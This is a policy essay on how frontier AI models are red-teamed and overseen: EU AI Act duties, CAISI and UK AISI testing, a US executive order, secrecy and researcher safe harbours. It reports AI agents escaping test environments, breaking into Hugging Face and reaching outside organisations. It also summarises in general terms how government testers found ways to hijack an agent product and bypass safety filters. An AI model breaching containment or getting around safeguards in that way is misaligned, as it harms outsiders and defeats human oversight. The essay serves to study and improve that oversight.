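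Neither threshold measures danger directly, and the EU's becomes less selective as computing power gets cheaper. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would face these duties. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models might pass 10^25 within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold and expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. Bertuzzi (2026), a journalist at the regulatory news service MLex, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. If the staff don't grow with the number of models, the AI Office will have less time to check each company's report.

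### The first inquiries

For the first year, the Commission could not enforce these duties. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, obtain access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). It can also fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

The Commission used the powers within weeks. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported in August that the Commission had demanded information from unnamed leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, identified OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients.

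OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments during the summer. OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's gained access to three outside organisations. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 2026), the Office then asked the companies to report every instance in which a model had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what they had changed as a result.

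*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. As of 6 December, the Commission had not opened any and was still assessing the companies' replies.

Lawyers doubt that the Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale and use, which would make little sense if everything before release were exempt. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

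Developers are supposed to be the right testers because they can test before release, but if the exemption is broad, the regulator has the least power at that stage. The incidents also show that testing can harm outsiders when the tested system is an agent that can break into computers.

### Is the practice consistent enough to rely on?

Feffer and colleagues object that red teaming varies too much to assure anyone that a model is safe. They compared six exercises: the 2023 DEF CON contest, Anthropic's crowdworker exercise, and the four company exercises that the Frontier Model Forum described. For each, they asked who the testers were, what they examined, which threats they considered, what resources they had and what happened afterwards. Feffer and colleagues also surveyed 104 research papers and read the public comments that NIST received on the order.

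All six exercises found problematic behaviour, but none led a company to withhold its model. Only three published examples of what they had found. None gave its full cost, and the accounts of repairs often had too little detail to show whether the developer had fixed the problem. Testers with little time kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce, so harder ones may have gone untested. The researchers suspect that a company's own team may never recommend blocking a release because of its conflict of interest, while outsiders who might recommend it usually lack the power to block one.

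The papers were just as varied. Of the 104, 69 dealt only with harms people disagree about, such as hate speech, and 19 dealt only with harms nearly everyone would call a fault, such as leaking private data.

Six exercises, picked from public reports, cannot represent the industry, and the companies may have done more than they disclosed. No company withheld a model, but that may be because the developers had already fixed the worst faults. In every case, red teaming caught harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The study therefore gives a strong reason to keep red teaming, and a fairly strong reason to distrust a company's statement that it has done so if it gives no details. Feffer and colleagues want companies that make such statements to answer a list of questions, including what level of risk was acceptable and who is responsible for the repairs.

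NIST's guidance does little to make developers test. It gives them a shared vocabulary for risks and types of red team, but the CAMLIS participants found parts of that vocabulary unclear, and no company has to follow the guidance or tell anyone its test results.

The EU Code does much better on reporting. Companies must answer many of the questions on Feffer and colleagues' list in their reports, and because the samples are random, they can't show only their model's best behaviour. However, the reports go to the AI Office, and the Act protects the trade secrets in them, so a hospital choosing between two models may learn no more than it would have in 2023.

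The Code partly addresses the question of who can stop a release. A signatory must not release a model whose risks are unacceptable, but it writes its own criteria for what is acceptable. The company therefore still has a conflict of interest, although it now has to defend its criteria to a regulator that can order a recall.

The Code does least to ensure consistency between companies. The meaning of "state of the art" changes over time, and two signatories could both comply while using different methods for different lengths of time. The focus on four severe risks should help, because people disagree less about these than about fairness. Companies must consider discrimination when they list possible risks, but it isn't one of the four that every signatory has to assess.

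The AI Office is trying to make at least the outside testers more comparable. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (October 2026) describes a planned system for scoring them on their qualifications and their freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Commission's *Call for participants* announces that the office will hold a workshop in January 2027 on "embedded" evaluators, independent testers who would have employee-like access to a company's internal models, staff and documents over an extended period. If this works, developers' exclusive access to unreleased models will no longer be a reason to leave the testing to them alone.

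## The case for government and independent testers

Two separate arguments support having people other than developers do some of the testing. Governments hold classified information about weapons and cyberattacks, so their testers can recognise a dangerous answer that a company's staff would miss. Independent outsiders, such as university researchers, have no stake in a model's release and so have less reason to test it leniently. However, government testers work for people with political and industrial interests in AI, and outside researchers, who may have no such interests, usually can't see secret information or an unreleased model.

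### What governments know

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains that the information is so sensitive that a private firm has trouble assessing the risk alone. A tester who doesn't know a secret can't tell whether a chatbot has revealed it. Staff of the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, therefore spent a year red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs at a classification level that Anthropic was allowed to see. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates questions about weapons from questions about nuclear power, medicine or policy.

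In a test on hundreds of invented prompts, the filter caught 94.8% of the weapons questions, flagged no harmless prompts, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that nearly three-quarters of the prompts were weapons questions. Such questions are rare in real use, so the test was a poor guide to how often the filter would flag ordinary users by mistake. On real traffic, it wrongly flagged some conversations about news from the Middle East, but a second check cleared them. Even so, the agency had turned secret knowledge into a working safeguard without revealing the secrets.

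### What CAISI has tested

The main US government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a NIST unit that began as the US AI Safety Institute. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

The unit signed its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. On 5 May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the two older agreements continued under updated terms. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, and in classified settings. Developers often supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, so that testers can measure what a model can do rather than how often it refuses.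 Experts from other agencies can take part.

By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased advanced models. NIST didn't list the evaluations, and the total may include tests done after release, so it is a weak guide to how often CAISI examined a model in time to affect its launch.

The most detailed public accounts of what CAISI found come from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements" and referred readers to the two companies' blog posts for details.

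OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes CAISI's testing of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. Its testers found two new vulnerabilities that, under certain circumstances, could have let a sophisticated attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. The testers first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker, but then found a way past those protections that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the vulnerabilities within one business day.

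Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the filters that stop people from bypassing Claude's safeguards. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested several versions of the filters and found weaknesses before and after release. Anthropic patched some individually, but one was serious enough that the company redesigned the filter system to deal with the whole class of attack.

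The British testers also spent months on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave them several things that a real attacker would lack:

- prototypes of safeguards that were not yet public;
- versions of the models with some guardrails removed;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse;
- accounts that OpenAI's enforcement system would not ban.

The testers sent more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led OpenAI to repair the product or retrain its filters. OpenAI points out that malicious users would have found some of these failures much harder to reach. A long list of faults from testers with this much access therefore doesn't mean a product is easy to abuse, but it gives the developer a chance to repair weaknesses before an attacker finds them.

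The companies chose which faults to describe, and both had an interest in presenting the partnership as a success. But the account is more believable because it is unflattering to OpenAI. A government team found a way to hijack a product already on sale, and OpenAI's own tests had missed the faults involved. This is good evidence that government specialists add something, although finding the faults at OpenAI took skill in computer security and machine learning, not classified knowledge.

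### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 relies much more on classified expertise. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop classified tests of models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director designates these models after consulting other security and science officials. The order never mentions CAISI, whose parent department, Commerce, has only a consulting role.

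The order also directed the agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" who will get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Several summaries misstate how long the government's access lasts. Gizmodo's *White House defangs AI testing unit at the worst possible time*, for example, describes access up to 30 days before a model's wider release. In the order, the 30 days are counted back from the developer's planned release to "other trusted partners", not from its public release. If a developer planned to release a model to a group of banks and power companies on 1 July and to the public on 1 August, the government's access could begin on 1 June, two months before the public release. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer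 that offered a single week would also meet the order's terms.

The order rules out any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model, so it gives the testers no power to stop a launch. But the administration has intervened by other means, requiring Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, according to a Congressional Research Service briefing. In the same briefing, the Research Service warns that the voluntary scheme could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

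The criteria in the order are narrow because the classified tests cover only cyber capability. A model that was poor at hacking but gave useful help with a biological weapon would not qualify on those tests. CAISI's remit includes biological and chemical weapons, but NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives it the lead only on unclassified evaluations.

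### A framework that outsiders can't read

An official said the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). White House staff went through it with companies on 4 August. That day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it.

Most of what outsiders know about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop* (2026). They said that the framework applies to closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. During the government's review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who used it, and the developer's own employees would have limited access. Officials encouraged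 companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible. Testing a near-final model makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but leaves less time to fix serious problems.

The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download and run. Testing before release arguably matters more for these, because the developer can't take them back and users can remove the safeguards. The government can still test an open model after release, as CAISI does with Chinese ones, but by then attackers can download it too.

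The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act and soon obtained 132 pages of records. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that the records revealed the framework only "very partly". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to hand over key documents, despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

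### The halt to CAISI's reports

A week after Trump signed the order, The Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo, relaying the report, named National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, objected in a 26 June letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He supported the NSA's role and agreed that foreign governments might steal or sabotage American technology, but he asked the administration to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers and that CAISI's reports on security weaknesses in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products.

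The halt was not complete, since NIST released CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, on 17 July. Chinese models may be an exception, because the administration instructed CAISI in its AI Action Plan to publish evaluations of them "as appropriate". Khanna quoted that instruction in August when he complained about the halt in *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI* (2026). In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, still described CAISI as having stopped publishing its research.

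By then CAISI also had less distance from the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the unit more influence and money. It needs both, as its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and it has no permanent director. In April, the White House removed one director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic,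 according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. A successor resigned within months.

CAISI's duties also include guarding against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards. It may be independent of any one developer, but these duties mean it isn't neutral about the American industry's success.

### How much needs to be secret?

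The security case for keeping test questions and unrepaired faults secret is strong. Developers could train their models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless. A detailed account of what a model can break into would help attackers choose their tools.

This reasoning doesn't extend to the framework's basic rules, because publishing the definition of a covered model, the length of a review or the method of choosing trusted partners would reveal no weakness in any product. While these rules stay private, only the companies in the process can plan around them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), senators called for a public framework in statute so that companies and their customers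 would know the rules.

Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the tests. Government bodies do make mistakes, as participants in NIST's unpublished exercise found when they tried out the agency's guidance. Outside the government, only the developers and researchers with whom officials choose to share the assessments can check a classified benchmark. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith" instead of evidence that people can verify.

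In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic described the flaws, the access they had given testers and the fixes they had made, and CAISI's parent agency directed the public to their posts. This seems a reasonable compromise. A general halt to CAISI's reports goes further than security requires, particularly for flaws a developer has already fixed.

### Testers without an invitation

Government testing leaves the conflict of interest partly in place, because developers take part voluntarily and can negotiate the terms. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that safety claims still rely "entirely" on tests by the companies or by vendors they select. That overlooks CAISI and the British institute, but it describes the commercial market well, where an evaluator that wants another contract has a reason not to upset the client. The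 federation proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit and fund evaluators. The EU's Code of Practice also tries to secure evaluators' independence, but developers still hire them.

Researchers can avoid this conflict by testing a released product without asking the developer, but then they may break its terms of service. Companies commonly forbid users to bypass safeguards or produce harmful content, which a red teamer has to attempt. The company can close the researcher's account, and in the United States it might also sue under laws against hacking or bypassing copy protection. These risks can deter research even if few companies sue. For example, a doctoral student whose project depends on one account may choose a safer topic.

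In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre, an AI researcher at MIT, and co-authors asked AI companies for a legal and a technical safe harbour. A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who test a system in good faith. Under the legal one, a company would not sue researchers who followed its rules for disclosing faults. Under the technical one, it would not suspend their accounts for the testing. Anyone suspended anyway could appeal. Universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers on the company's behalf, which would keep out impostors and stop the company from giving access only to researchers it expected to be friendly.

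OpenAI's work with the British institute shows why the technical promise matters. Late in the testing, the search for a method that defeated all the safeguards set off so many warnings that OpenAI's system would probably have banned an ordinary user, or an equally skilled independent researcher, before they found one. The government testers could continue because OpenAI had turned off the bans for them.

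Developers still have legitimate reasons to limit access. An attacker can pose as a researcher, and a company often can't tell from the messages which one it is dealing with. A model with its safeguards removed would be dangerous if a tester leaked it or lost control of it. Outside testers may also see trade secrets, and someone has to read all their reports. These reasons justify checking people carefully before giving them an unprotected model. They are much weaker grounds for banning someone who tests a product already on sale and reports the results privately, since malicious users have access to the same product.

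A safe harbour protects researchers but doesn't ensure that anyone acts on their findings. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which Longpre and a larger group published in 2025, therefore combined it with standard flaw reports, coordination centres and disclosure programmes that cover more than security holes. Today, a researcher who finds a fault shared by several companies' models may have to contact each developer separately, and may not have contact details for them.

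### What lawmakers propose

Safe harbours of this kind depend on companies' goodwill unless a legislature requires them. Illinois has taken a different approach with an audit law, SB 315. An auditor typically checks whether a company followed its procedures and kept accurate records, while a red team attacks the model itself. An audit could reveal that a developer skipped its tests, but it might not uncover a fault that the tests missed.

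In Congress, the leading proposals of late 2026 would give the job of testing to the federal government. In early December, Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* listed three major ones, none of them law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, which Executive Order 14409 does not. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see models long before the final month before release. The third proposal is Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act.

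A power to block releases would make it harder for a developer to ignore a bad result. It would also create more reason to put political pressure on the testers, and the new regulator would belong to the same department as CAISI, whose director held the job for four days. None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so states could continue requiring audits by people who don't answer to the White House.
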